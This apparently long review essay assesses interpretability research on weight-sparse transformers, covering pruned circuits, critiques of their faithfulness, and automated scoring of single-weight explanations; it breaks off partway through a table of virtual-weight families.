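Counting edges favours sparse models, because any given set of neurons has fewer nonzero weights among them when most weights are zero. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a trained vision transformer, retrained it to recover accuracy, and extracted a circuit for each of 100 image classes. These circuits had about a third and a ninth as many weights, respectively, as the dense model's circuits, which is close to what removing weights at random would give. They had slightly more nodes, between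 15.6% and 15.9% of all nodes, compared with 15.0% for the dense model's circuits.

This does not refute the 16-fold figure, because Zhang removed weights from a model trained without a limit on how many could be nonzero. Zhang suggests that such a limit during training might organise the computation differently, but did not test this by training a sparse vision transformer from scratch. The 16-fold figure would be more convincing if it also held for nodes.

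### Closing a string

The clearest circuit in the sparse models closes strings, using 12 nodes and nine edges. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), the embedding puts double quotation marks on one residual channel and single quotation marks on another. The circuit's two neurons are in the first MLP layer and write their activations back to the residual stream. One is a "quote detector" that responds to both kinds of mark, and the other is a "quote type classifier" whose activation has a different sign for each kind.

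An attention head in layer 10 uses the detector's output as its key and the classifier's output as its value. The query at the end of the string is a positive constant, so the head's score is high at the opening mark, where the key is high. If the score were 8 there and 0 at fifty other positions (invented figures), the head would take 98% of its input from the opening mark. The head copies the classifier's value from that position, and the sign of the result determines which closing mark becomes more likely.

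This description accounts for all nine edges. Four weights connect the two token channels to the two neurons, two carry the neurons' outputs to the stream, the key and the value use one each, and the last writes the head's output. Each weight's role is easy to state. For example, the weight from the single-mark channel to the classifier neuron makes that neuron negative on single marks.

Gao and colleagues also checked parts of this account on ordinary code. Across the whole training distribution, the channel that the head writes to is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. They chose this example because it is unusually clean, and some other nodes in the circuit respond to other things. Replacing the query with a constant throughout the training text raised the loss by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 for setting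 it to zero, so the constant leaves a small part of what the query does unexplained.

### Could one find these circuits without a task?

Gao and colleagues hope that researchers will eventually be able to label the nodes of a sparse model and then read circuits directly from the edges, without first choosing a task. To judge how close they were, they counted every edge connecting the parts of three circuits to the rest of the network.

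| Circuit | Parts counted | Edges in all | Could one trace it without task data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 2 neurons, 2 attention channels | 41 (9 used) | They are optimistic |
| Tracking a variable's type | 7 attention channels | 100 | It may be difficult |
| Counting nested brackets | 6 channels | 283, plus 1,217 from parts left out of the description | It would probably be difficult |

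The circuit for a variable's type works in two steps. One attention head copies the variable's name to the position where the program first assigns the variable a set or a string. When the name appears again, a second head uses it to find that position and retrieve the type.

The bracket circuit starts with three residual channels that mark each opening bracket. One head averages these marks over the preceding text, which gives a rough measure of how deeply nested the list is, and a later head turns the measure into a yes-or-no signal for closing two brackets at once. The 1,217 further edges belong to 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons that Gao and colleagues removed to simplify the description. One of the removed layers amplified the nesting signal, so they rescaled the signal to compensate. They warn that such rescaling can hide superposition, though they think it was harmless here.

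These counts suggest that reading a sparse model without a task is barely feasible even in favourable cases. The three circuits were among the simplest, and each took a researcher about a day even with task data. The counts are also indirect evidence, because they show how many weights someone would have to read but not whether each weight has a describable role. The optimism about the string circuit is a judgement rather than the result of an attempt.

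Some channels also carry information in how strongly they are active, which makes the weights connected to them harder to interpret. One node in the bracket task takes three values, for positions outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. Explaining a weight applied to this node requires explaining all three. Gao and colleagues tried to replace every node in their circuits with a two-valued version. At a fixed total size, this generally worked better in models with more nonzero weights, so the sparsest models are not the easiest to interpret by every measure.

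### When pruning finds the wrong circuit

The pruning objective only requires a circuit to produce the right answers with few nodes. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, tested whether a circuit can do this without working the way the full model does, using two-layer models trained on simple stories. One model was dense, with 1.4 million weights, and three were sparse, with 0.5 to 1.3 million nonzero weights.

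The main result mostly replicated, with circuit size this time measured by the number of nodes. On two tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On a third, predicting whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable, but Drori found four signs that they could misrepresent the model.

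Drori tested pruning on a nonsense version of a pronoun task. In the original, the model reads a clause about a named character and must continue with "he" or "she". Drori changed the required answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female names. The model had no reason to have learned this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The original task needed only about 10 nodes, but pruning is still a poor guide to the model's actual behaviours because it can find circuits for behaviours the model doesn't have.

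The pruned circuit for the sensible pronoun task lacked an important attention pattern. In the full model, one head attends strongly to the name. The circuit kept none of that head's query or key nodes, so the head attended equally to every position. The circuit still worked because the value nodes it kept were active on names and almost inactive elsewhere.

Other nodes changed roles after pruning. One was positive on male names in the full model but negative on female names in the pruned one. Another looked like a question detector in the pruned model, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence did not indicate whether the sentence was a question.

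The last sign came from prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun must match the first name. The two names in the pruning data always had opposite genders, so a circuit could pick the right pronoun either by matching the first name's gender or by taking the opposite of the second's. Drori ran the search 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. On new prompts with two names of the same gender, many of the 77 circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero, as expected from the second rule. The full model gave it an average probability of 81%, so it must have relied mainly on the first rule.

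Normalisation probably contributes to these failures. The model divides the stream by its overall size before a layer uses it, so removing most nodes shrinks the stream and magnifies what the remaining nodes add. For example, a contribution of 1 would become 0.1 in a stream of size 10, but 0.5 if pruning shrank the stream to size 2. When Drori held the divisor at its value in the full model, circuits needed many more nodes. They generalised better to same-gender prompts in one sparse model but worse in a smaller one, so this correction is at best a partial remedy. Zhang used a similar correction and found that without it, circuits in pruned vision models could look smaller than the dense model's. Drori's comparison of sparse and dense models did not include the correction, so it gives only limited support to the claim that sparse models use fewer nodes.

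### How far the criticism reaches

Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed and that the results are little evidence of whether sparse training itself is promising. Gao and colleagues switched nodes off by setting them to their average values, whereas Drori set them to zero because this gave smaller circuits. In hindsight, Drori thought that averages might have given more faithful circuits, though these would have needed about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. One commenter was surprised that zeros gave smaller circuits, having generally found the opposite. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also warns that the choice of ablation can change which circuit a method recovers.

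Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits fail a stricter test called causal scrubbing. Part of that test replaces each supposedly irrelevant node with values it takes on other text, instead of with its average. They defended using averages by arguing that unnatural activations should hurt performance much more often than help it. That is plausible for a random set of ablations, but pruning searches for the set that works best. Another commenter, who works on splitting weights into learned components, had seen similar failures and argued that they arise because, with enough nodes to choose from, one can remove a set whose effects cancel in just the right way. The commenter's remedy was to let an adversary choose which of the discarded nodes to switch off.

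Commenters also debated some earlier experiments that Drori had cited, in which masking alone made networks with random weights perform well on vision tasks. One reader compared this to searching a heap of randomly shaped metal until a usable screw turns up, and argued that finding one wouldn't show that a screw's shape reveals nothing about its purpose. The analogy seems to favour Drori, because finding the screw is evidence of a long search, not of what the scrap was for. The reader also took the experiments for an instance of the lottery ticket hypothesis, but withdrew this after learning that the hypothesis concerns subnetworks that are trained further.

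In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) independently trained a sparse model the size of GPT-2 Small on web text and extracted circuits for four tasks. On two of the tasks, ablating the circuit barely reduced performance or even improved it, so the circuit was not necessary. This is limited evidence of a problem, because they trained the model without sparse activations and ranked nodes by an estimate of their individual effects, a kind of method that Gao and colleagues had found much worse than learned switches.

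The best-supported parts of the original work are those that Gao and colleagues checked in the unpruned model. They predicted from the bracket circuit that an unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment would make the unpruned model close a flat list as if it were nested, and it did. This prediction would probably have failed if the circuit existed only after pruning. The 16-fold difference in size lacks this kind of support because it comes directly from the pruning search.

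### What this means for explaining a single weight

Suppose a pruned circuit includes a weight *w* that feeds a node labelled "question detector". A behaviour-first explanation would be that *w* helps detect questions. If the node detects questions only after pruning, that explanation is wrong for the original model, even on the task the researcher chose. The researcher can avoid this mistake by checking the node's activations in the full model, but then much of the evidence for the label comes from outside the circuit.

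Per-weight explanation avoids this particular problem because it sets only one weight to zero and leaves the rest of the model in place. Everything upstream of *w* keeps its original value, the size of the stream usually changes little, and no other ablations can be chosen to cancel each other's effects. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim applied this approach to models from Gao and colleagues and from Drori, and found reliable short descriptions for a minority of the nonzero weights. Their method does search, by trying many descriptions and keeping the best, but testing the chosen description on new text is a fairly direct check on that.

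However, ablating weights one at a time does not reveal how they work together. The string circuit is informative because it connects nine weights into an algorithm, which nine separate rules for when each weight matters would not describe. Faithful circuits would still be worth having, particularly in sparse models, where the parts are small enough to describe.

### The price of zeros

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. One reason is that modern graphics processors do most of their arithmetic in units built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100 chip, these units manage about 989 trillion operations per second, against about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. When the nonzero weights are scattered irregularly, a program must either multiply all the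 zeros too or use the slower part of the chip. The slower part became the better choice only when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero.

Training these models is inefficient. They start dense, and even after most of their weights are zero, training still computes gradients and AdamW's running averages for every weight. Many neurons also stop working during training. Gao and colleagues expect to reduce this inefficiency considerably, but think that irregularly sparse models can never be as efficient as dense ones on any hardware.

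*When Data Is Scarce* (2026) found that, when training data are limited, sparse models matched the accuracy of dense ones with about 8 to 10 times fewer training operations. This looks like the opposite result, but the study chose the level of sparsity that makes best use of computation, which may be far from the level that makes circuits small, and counting operations ignores how slowly a chip may perform them. An alternative that takes less computation is to keep the weights dense and limit how many neurons are active at once. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) found that this produces neurons with mostly single meanings, and that moderately widening the model can make up for extreme sparsity. This would help more with interpreting the neuron at one end of a weight than the channel at the other.

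The other limit is size. Gao and colleagues eventually want to train a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, but they could not get beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still lists this as a challenge. In a comment on Gao and colleagues' announcement, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would extend to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues accept in their paper that capable models may do complex things in ways that have no simple description.

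### From sparse models back to dense ones

Since sparse models are unlikely to replace dense ones, Gao and colleagues also tried to use them to explain dense models. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" between the two before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder, which converts the dense model's activations into sparse ones, and a decoder, which converts them back. Training rewards accurate conversion and hybrid runs that match the dense model's predictions. In a hybrid run, the computation starts in one model, crosses a bridge and finishes in the other.

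They tested the bridges by editing channel values. In a four-layer sparse model, they found a channel that distinguishes single from double quotation marks. They gave the models a double-quoted string, changed the channel to the value it would have for a single-quoted one, and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply. A second edit, to a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well.

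These two examples show that a labelled channel in the sparse model can correspond to something usable in the dense one, but they don't explain the dense model's weights. A bridge converts activations, and no single weight in the dense model has a counterpart in the sparse one. The two models may also reach the same activations by different calculations.

Other researchers have tried to make an already trained model sparse. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that makes attention sparse without raising the loss, after which fewer components take part in a given behaviour. Yan and colleagues approximate each weight matrix as the product of two sparse ones, *W* ≈ *AB*. They replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small with such products and adjusted the nonzero entries, reaching a loss of 3.44 nats using 20.6 million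 tokens of text. Their sparse model trained from scratch, with the same number of nonzero weights, needed 2.9 billion tokens to reach 3.45.

That is a large saving, but the sparsity is mild by comparison, since the factors together have about a third as many nonzero entries as the original matrices had weights. The method also changes which weights there are to explain. An entry of *A* connects a channel to a new unit inside the matrix, and the original weight between a channel and a neuron becomes approximately a sum over the units that connect them.

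## Ablating one weight at a time

Even a small sparse model has too many nonzero weights for a person to examine each one. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim automated the job in July 2026. Their pipeline uses a language model to propose short rules for when each weight matters, then checks the best rule on new text. This is the most direct test so far of whether a raw weight has an explanation that holds over all of a model's inputs.

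*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes how Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim began by looking at weights by eye. The two picked nonzero weights at random from Gao and colleagues' Python model, zeroed each one, and read text on which this had effects of different sizes. They also read text that activated the channel or neuron at either end of the weight. They put the results on a website, Weightpedia. For each weight, they aimed to write code that correctly predicts when that weight matters.

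### From a weight to a rule

For a weight *w* in an MLP layer, the pipeline computes the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without *w* at every position in the text. It keeps the positions with the largest divergences until they add up to 90% of the total. If the divergences were 5, 3 and 1 at three positions and totalled 1 across all the others, it would keep those three.

A language model, Gemini 3 Flash in the main runs, then receives these positions with eight tokens of context on either side. It writes a predicate, a Python function that takes the text and a position and returns true or false. For one weight in Gao and colleagues' model, the predicate returns true when the current token is "import" or "from", the Python keywords for loading other code. The pipeline collects 100 candidate predicates for each weight and keeps the one with the best score.

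The language model also writes a one-line description of each predicate, but the pipeline tests only the code, and the two can differ. For example, one description is "next token is an inflectional suffix", but its code checks whether the current token is "ed", "ing" or a similar ending.

The pipeline shows the language model the positions where predictions changed, but the predicate has to pick out the positions where *w* should be active. These can be far apart, because attention carries information forward. For example, a weight that acts on an opening quotation mark might change a prediction twenty tokens later, and a window of eight tokens around that prediction would not include the mark. Such a weight could have a simple rule that the pipeline is unlikely to find.

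### Scoring the rule

The score depends on four measurements of the model's average loss. Let *L*₀ be the loss of the intact model and *L*_off the loss with *w* set to zero everywhere. *L*_in is the loss when *w* is active only where the predicate holds, and *L*_out is the loss when *w* is active only where it does not hold. Then:

recovery = 1 − (*L*_in − *L*₀) / (*L*_off − *L*₀)

inverse = 1 − (*L*_out − *L*₀) / (*L*_off − *L*₀)

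score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2.34000 nats, and removing the weight raises it to 2.34040. Restoring the weight where the predicate holds lowers the loss to 2.34004, so the recovery is 1 − 0.00004/0.00040 = 0.90. Restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss to 2.34038, so the inverse is 1 − 0.00038/0.00040 = 0.05. The score is 0.90, the smaller of the recovery (0.90) and one minus the inverse (0.95).

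Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim count a weight as interpretable if its best predicate scores at least 0.75 and is true at no more than half of all positions. Without the second condition, a predicate that is always true would get a perfect score, because its recovery is 1 and its inverse is 0. The condition also limits the score a predicate can get by chance. A predicate that is true at a fraction *p* of positions, chosen at random, recovers about *p* of the effect and has an inverse of about 1 − *p*, so it scores about *p*, which the condition caps at 0.5.

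This limit on coverage seems to matter more than the inverse. If a weight's effect never spread from one position to another, recovery and inverse would add up to exactly 1, and the two numbers in the score would be the same. Attention does spread effects, but recovery and inverse still add up to about 1 in the published examples: 0.34 and 0.65 for one weight, 0.94 and 0.07 for another, 0.27 and 0.73 for a third. The limit is also fairly lenient. A predicate that covers half of all positions and recovers 75% of the effect passes, although the weight's average effect at those positions is only three times its average effect elsewhere.

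However, the limit excludes one kind of short, true explanation: that a weight matters nearly everywhere. Drori found that the nodes whose ablation did the most damage often had dense activations with no obvious meaning, and suspected that these nodes worked like a constant. A weight connected to such a node may be easy to explain but still fail the test.

The test is also unreliable for weights with almost no net effect on the loss. The pipeline uses KL divergence to find the positions but loss to score the predicate, and a weight can change many predictions while helping about as much as it hurts. Suppose that removing a weight adds 10 units of loss at some positions and subtracts 9 at others, for a net effect of 1. A predicate that covers 6 of the 10 units and 4 of the 9 has a recovery of (6 − 4)/1 = 2. Small differences in which positions the predicate covers can push the score well above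 1 or below 0, so the bound of 0.5 for a random predicate holds only on average. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim mark scores as unreliable when the net effect is below 0.00001 nats.

Another loophole is that the predicate can depend on text after the position it is applied to. A predicate that uses the next token could select the places where the weight happens to help, even though the model has no access to that token when predicting. Most of the reported predicates test only one token, so this probably matters for few weights.

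### Four models

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled nonzero weights from the MLP layers of four models. The two sparse models are Gao and colleagues' Python model and one of Drori's models of simple stories. The two dense models are Drori's, which has the same architecture and training data as Drori's sparse one, and Pythia-70m, a small model trained on a broad mix of text. They left out attention weights, which are poorer candidates for interpretation because their coordinates are less constrained.

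They cut each corpus into 12 slices to guard against predicates that fit one sample of text by luck. The pipeline wrote and chose predicates on the first slice and tested them on the second. For the strictest measure, they scored each predicate on the other ten slices. A weight counted as robustly interpretable only if its average score reached 0.75 and was clearly distinguishable from a "not interpretable" baseline, given how much the score varied between slices.

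| Model | Same text as the rule | One new slice | Robust over ten slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% ± 3.9 | 35.3% ± 3.9 | 15.0% ± 1.7 |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% ± 1.5 | 17.2% ± 1.4 | 9.6% ± 1.1 |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% ± 1.4 | 9.0% ± 1.2 | 1.5% ± 0.6 |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% ± 0.9 | 5.0% ± 0.6 | 0.4% ± 0.3 |

The abstract of the July 2026 preprint gives a range of 12 to 31% for the sparse models, which matches none of these columns. An abstract of the same study for the machine-learning conference ICML, titled *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones, which are the rates on one new slice. The robust rates of 15.0% and 9.6% are safer to quote. By that measure, most of the nonzero weights in both sparse models failed.

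Drori's two models make the fairest comparison because they differ mainly in sparsity. The sparse model's pass rate is about 8 percentage points higher in every column. Both models' rates fall by about 12 points from the loosest test to the strictest, as would happen if a similar share of weights in each had passed by chance. The ratio between the rates rises from 1.6 to 6.4 while the difference stays about the same, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's claim that stricter testing widens the gap between sparse and dense models holds for this pair only if the gap is measured as a ratio.

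The standard errors are a reason for some caution in comparing figures across a row. If they are ordinary standard errors for a proportion, the sample from Gao and colleagues' model was about 150 weights in the first two columns and about 440 in the third, so part of the fall from 35.3% to 15.0% might come from testing different weights. By the same calculation, the robust rates for the dense models rest on about six weights from Drori's model and about two from Pythia.

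The ten slices also show how much a score depends on the choice of text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim defined reliability as the share of the variation in scores across a model's weights that is not due to differences between slices. It was about 85 to 90% for the sparse models and 47% for Pythia. So a high score in a sparse model usually reflects something stable about the weight, while in Pythia it is about as likely to reflect the choice of text.

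Interpretable weights were most common among those with large effects. The effect of removing a single weight ranged from less than 0.000001 nats to more than 0.001. Even among sparse-model weights with an effect of at least 0.0001 nats, only about a quarter were robustly interpretable, and the rest had no rule that passed. The "import" or "from" weight is one of the clearest examples. Removing it raises the loss by 0.00042 nats, and its rule recovers essentially all of that increase.

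The four models ranked in the same order at every threshold tested, with every number of candidates from 1 to 150, and with all four language models used to write the predicates. But changing the language model shifted the percentages by up to about 30 points, and stronger language models found more rules. An interpretability rate therefore depends on the language model that writes the rules as well as on the weights. A rerun with a current language model might well find more rules.

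The choice of text may also have lowered the result for Gao and colleagues' model, whose original training data are not public. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim substituted CodeParrot, a public collection of Python code. The model's loss was 2.34 nats on CodeParrot, compared with 3.70 on simple English stories and 4.50 on French Wikipedia, so CodeParrot is at least closer to the training data than either of those. But Lin and colleagues found that existing collections of Python code usually contain comments, names and strings with words this model never learned. The examples that activated its neurons most strongly made little sense until Lin and colleagues simplified the code.

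In their conclusion, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim write that the great majority of parameters in the sparse models have explanations. That majority includes the zeros, which are easy to explain because they do nothing. In a model with 99% zeros, explaining 15% of the other weights brings the total to 99.15%, and explaining none of them would still leave it at 99%. A researcher can learn from each zero that two parts of the model are not directly connected, but can learn almost nothing from the total about whether the working parts make sense.

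### What the rules look like

Most predicates look up a single token. Some check a neighbouring token, and few look further than two or three tokens away. The predicates have a median length of two to four lines of code, about the same for dense and sparse models, so the sparse models' higher rates do not come from more elaborate rules.

The rules for the digit neuron's nine input weights differ. Some cover numbers of one particular length and others cover numbers in general, which a label such as "detects digits" would hide. However, each weight comes from a different channel and has no effect wherever that channel is zero. If a channel carries two-digit numbers, the rule for its weight may simply describe the channel. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compare the weights' rules with the neuron's activations but not with the channels' activations, so it is hard to tell how much explaining a weight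 adds to explaining its channel.

They also examined two neurons from the string-closing circuit, one of the most readable circuits known. They describe one neuron as active on double quotation marks and the other as active on single ones, whereas Gao and colleagues describe a general detector and a classifier. Some of the input weights have nearly perfect rules, with scores of 0.98 and 0.99, but others have no good rule of this kind. One in the double-mark neuron scores 0.00, and one in the single-mark neuron scores 0.34.

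Another weight in that circuit keeps the model from predicting a closing mark while a string is still open. The best predicate scored −0.98 when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim allowed predicates to test only the current token, and 0.83 when they also allowed tests of tokens up to eight positions back. The improvement makes sense because the same quotation mark can open or close a string, and telling which requires earlier tokens.

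A recovery of −0.98 means that switching the weight on only where the rule held left the loss almost twice as far from its original value as switching the weight off everywhere. A useless rule that held at one irrelevant position would have scored about 0. The low score therefore shows that the language model proposed misleading rules, but it does not measure how well the best possible one-token rule would do.

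The most detailed example is a neuron in Drori's sparse model. Its activation is highest on speech verbs such as "announced" and "whispered" and lowest on "is" and "are". It has 86 nonzero input weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim profiled the 20 whose removal produced the largest change at any one position, because the other 66 had effects too small to measure on their sample. They sorted the 20 into five groups:

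| Where the weight matters | Number of weights | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Speech verbs ("said", "roared", "whispered") | 6 | Raise the activation |
| Mental verbs ("thought", "believed") | 3 | Lower it |
| "Would" and "could" | 1 | Lower it |
| Commas and full stops | 7 | Lower it |
| Narrower patterns, such as the word "as" | 3 | Specific to the pattern |

The grouping describes the neuron much more fully than the label "speech-verb detector", especially because it shows that the neuron separates speech verbs from similar words. But the evidence doesn't fully support parts of it. The mental verbs include "thanks", which is not a mental verb. The rule for "would" and "could" has a recovery of only 0.27, so it fails the test, but Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim keep it because it fits the neighbouring weights. The rule for "as" has a recovery of 1.22. Taken at face value, this means that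 the model would do slightly better if the weight were active only on "as", so the weight slightly hurts performance elsewhere.

They also suggest that the punctuation weights explain much of the low activation on "is" and "are", because those verbs often come one or two tokens after punctuation in the stories. But an MLP neuron handles one position at a time, so a weight that matters only at a comma cannot lower the neuron's activation at a later verb. Either the weight also acts at the verb, which its rule doesn't mention, or other weights lower the activation there.

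### When a weight matters and what it does

Even a perfect rule does not show what a weight does. The rule for the "import" or "from" weight leaves open whether the weight makes the names of code libraries more likely or makes something else less likely. The sign of a weight only partly settles this, because a channel can also carry negative values, and a negative weight applied to a negative value raises the neuron's activation. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim came closer to a real explanation with the speech-verb neuron, because they combined the rules with the signs of the weights and the neuron's activations.

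They regard their rates as a lower bound, since Python tests on nearby tokens can't express many reasonable explanations. It is hard, for example, to write such a test for whether a phrase refers to a person, or whether a string opened thirty tokens ago is still open. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) developed a richer language for describing what activates a model's learned features. It can match an exact string, all the forms of a word, or any word in a category such as colours, and it can restrict a match to a context such as politics. On features from GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B, these descriptions were about as accurate as ordinary English and shorter, with a median of 41 characters compared with 55 and 139 for two methods that used English.

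In such a language, the speech verbs would need one category instead of a list of words. But another language model has to decide what belongs to the category, whereas anyone can run a Python function over millions of tokens and get the same answer every time. Boggust and colleagues did not test their language on weights. A richer language would also have more ways to fit a sample by luck, so the tests on new text would matter even more.

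All 12 slices also come from the same kind of text, as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out. A rule that holds for Python code from CodeParrot might fail on unusual code, and these results don't show how often.

### What one deletion can miss

Removing part of a model measures only the effect that the rest of the model doesn't compensate for. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 Small. Three attention heads help to produce "Mary" after "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The model's score for "Mary" normally exceeds its score for "John" by 2.57. Removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and the eight backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

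A backup may be undetectable until the part it replaces is gone. Gong and colleagues prove that a backup and an irrelevant part can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same lack of effect when removed. In that case, no method that examines each part separately in the intact model can tell them apart. They therefore remove the main heads first, then look for heads whose removal now has a larger effect. This ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that left the main heads in place.

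*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that compensation also occurs when individual heads are ablated over ordinary training text, not just on carefully chosen sentences. The compensation was imperfect and varied from head to head. This matters for per-weight explanation, which also averages over ordinary text.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts don't switch on in response to damage. They studied how four language models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carry over half of the effect. Instead of simply deleting that signal, they varied its strength *λ*, where 1 is the normal signal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. They then measured how much other parts of the model contributed to the correct answer. For most of these parts, the contribution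 followed a straight line:

contribution = *a* + *γλ*

Of 81 parts, 68 had a slope *γ* reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A part with a negative slope already opposes the signal in the intact model, so weakening the signal also weakens this effect. For example, with the invented values *a* = 0.5 and *γ* = −2, the part contributes −1.5 at full signal strength and 0.5 when the signal is gone. This change looks like a repair, even though nothing new has become active.

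These studies did not involve ablating single weights, so their relevance here is an inference. If other parts of a model respond in proportion to any disturbance, they will offset even the tiny one caused by removing a single weight. If this compensation hid half of the weight's effect at every position, the numerator and denominator of the recovery formula would both halve, and the recovery would stay the same. But if compensation is uneven, the predicate may describe where the rest of the model fails to compensate, rather than where the weight contributes to the model's computation. If the model compensated fully for a weight's removal, ablating it would have no measurable effect for the pipeline to explain.

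Explanations of single weights also don't add up to an explanation of many weights together. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, replaced the outputs of attention heads in GPT-2 Small with their values on altered sentences. Replacing all 144 heads reduced the model's preference for the right name by 3.68, but replacing only the 26 heads in the known circuit reduced it by about 4.7. Replacing some of the other heads must have partly offset the reduction.

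Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction between a part and the rest of the model is at most proportional to the size of the change in each, and is zero if everything downstream is linear. Ablating a single weight usually causes a small change, so any two weights should interact very little. But the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of weights. If 1,000 weights each had an effect of 0.001, their separate effects would add up to 1. If each pair interacted by only 0.000001, the 499,500 pairs would add about another 0.5. So even if the rule for each weight were accurate, the rules together could describe a layer poorly.

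### Dense weights may be harder to measure

Removing one weight from a dense model usually changes the loss very little, because thousands of other weights contribute to the same sums. The low rates for dense models could therefore mean that their weights have no short explanations, or that the effects of removing them are too small to measure.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim reply that sparse models do better even among weights with effects of similar size. This is a good reply to the simplest form of the objection. However, Drori's dense model has few weights with large effects, and the Pythia sample has none with an effect of at least 0.0001 nats. Most of the comparison is therefore between weights with small effects, where the scores are least reliable.

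Weights matched by the size of their net effect can also differ in how noisy their scores are. Ablating one weight might raise the loss by 0.00002 nats because the weight helps at a few positions and does nothing elsewhere. Another might have the same total effect because it helps slightly at half of all positions and hurts slightly at the rest. Scoring the second weight as precisely takes far more text, and weights in dense models are more likely to be of that kind. Since the robust test requires a precise score, more text might let some dense weights pass, although it would not help those that lack a good rule.

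Setting a weight to zero may put dense models at a disadvantage. Li and Subramani point out that zero is an arbitrary value for a part's activation, and that alternatives include an average, a value from another input, and the constant that least harms the model. Zero is less arbitrary for a weight, because it means there is no connection. But removing a weight also removes any constant amount it was adding. Suppose a channel holds 3 on digits and 2 on everything else, and the weight is 0.5. Setting the weight to zero takes 1.5 from the neuron's input on digits and 1 everywhere else. Only the difference of 0.5 is specific to digits, but the change affects every position, so a rule about digits would probably fail. Adding the weight's average contribution back to the neuron's bias would avoid this by testing only the part that varies.

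This problem should be smaller in Gao and colleagues' model, because most of the values passing between its parts are exactly zero. On average, a weight into a neuron has no effect at most positions, which makes it easier to write a rule for the remaining ones. The high rate for this model may therefore be due as much to its sparse activations as to its sparse weights. Nobody has yet run the pipeline on a model that has only one of the two.

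The low rates do not rule out short explanations for many dense weights, but there are other reasons to doubt that such explanations exist. In comments on a more optimistic essay about neurons, Heimersheim expected computation in large language models to be spread across many neurons, mainly because the models seem to perform more independent computations than they have neurons. Heimersheim also warned that explanations based on the examples that activate a neuron most strongly can be plausible but incomplete. If computation is spread out in this way, the weights into those neurons will often serve several computations, and better measurement would only confirm that a single short rule doesn't fit them.

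## Measurements on ordinary dense models: neurons and the connections between them

If a raw weight in a dense model serves several computations at once, one can instead multiply the weight matrices together and study the connections between units whose meanings are known. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) did this for a whole one-layer transformer in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, and found many connections hard to interpret even when the units at both ends were interpretable. That same year, researchers at several organisations argued that the neurons of large models are much more interpretable than most of the field had thought. Every weight in an MLP layer has a neuron at one end, so their argument is also relevant to raw weights, though less than one might expect.

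### From 2.9 million weights to 331 million

The transformer has 256 residual channels, four attention heads, 1,024 neurons and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. Turner and colleagues trained it on English text and computer code. They left out normalisation, so the direct effect of one unit on another is a fixed product of matrices. For example, the direct effect of the token "IN" on the model's score for "E" as the next token is a sum over the channels *c*:

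Σ_c W_embed["IN", *c*] · W_unembed[*c*, "E"]

This sum is one virtual weight, and 512 raw weights go into it. The model converts the scores, called logits, into probabilities.

Tokens and logits are readable as they stand, but neurons may not be. Turner and colleagues therefore replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder, an auxiliary network that they trained to predict the layer's output from its input. It has 4,096 units, called features, and a penalty during training keeps most of them off at any one time. The transcoder makes some errors, so they add the difference back as a separate correction, and the expanded model then reproduces the original's outputs. Its virtual weights fall into six families:

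| Family | What each weight connects | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens→Logits | The current token or its position, to a logit | 21.0 million |
| Features→Logits | A feature, to a logit | 16.8 million |
| Tokens→Features | The current token or its position, to a feature | 21.0 million |
| Tokens→OV→Logits | A token or position that a head copies from, to a logit | 83.9 million |
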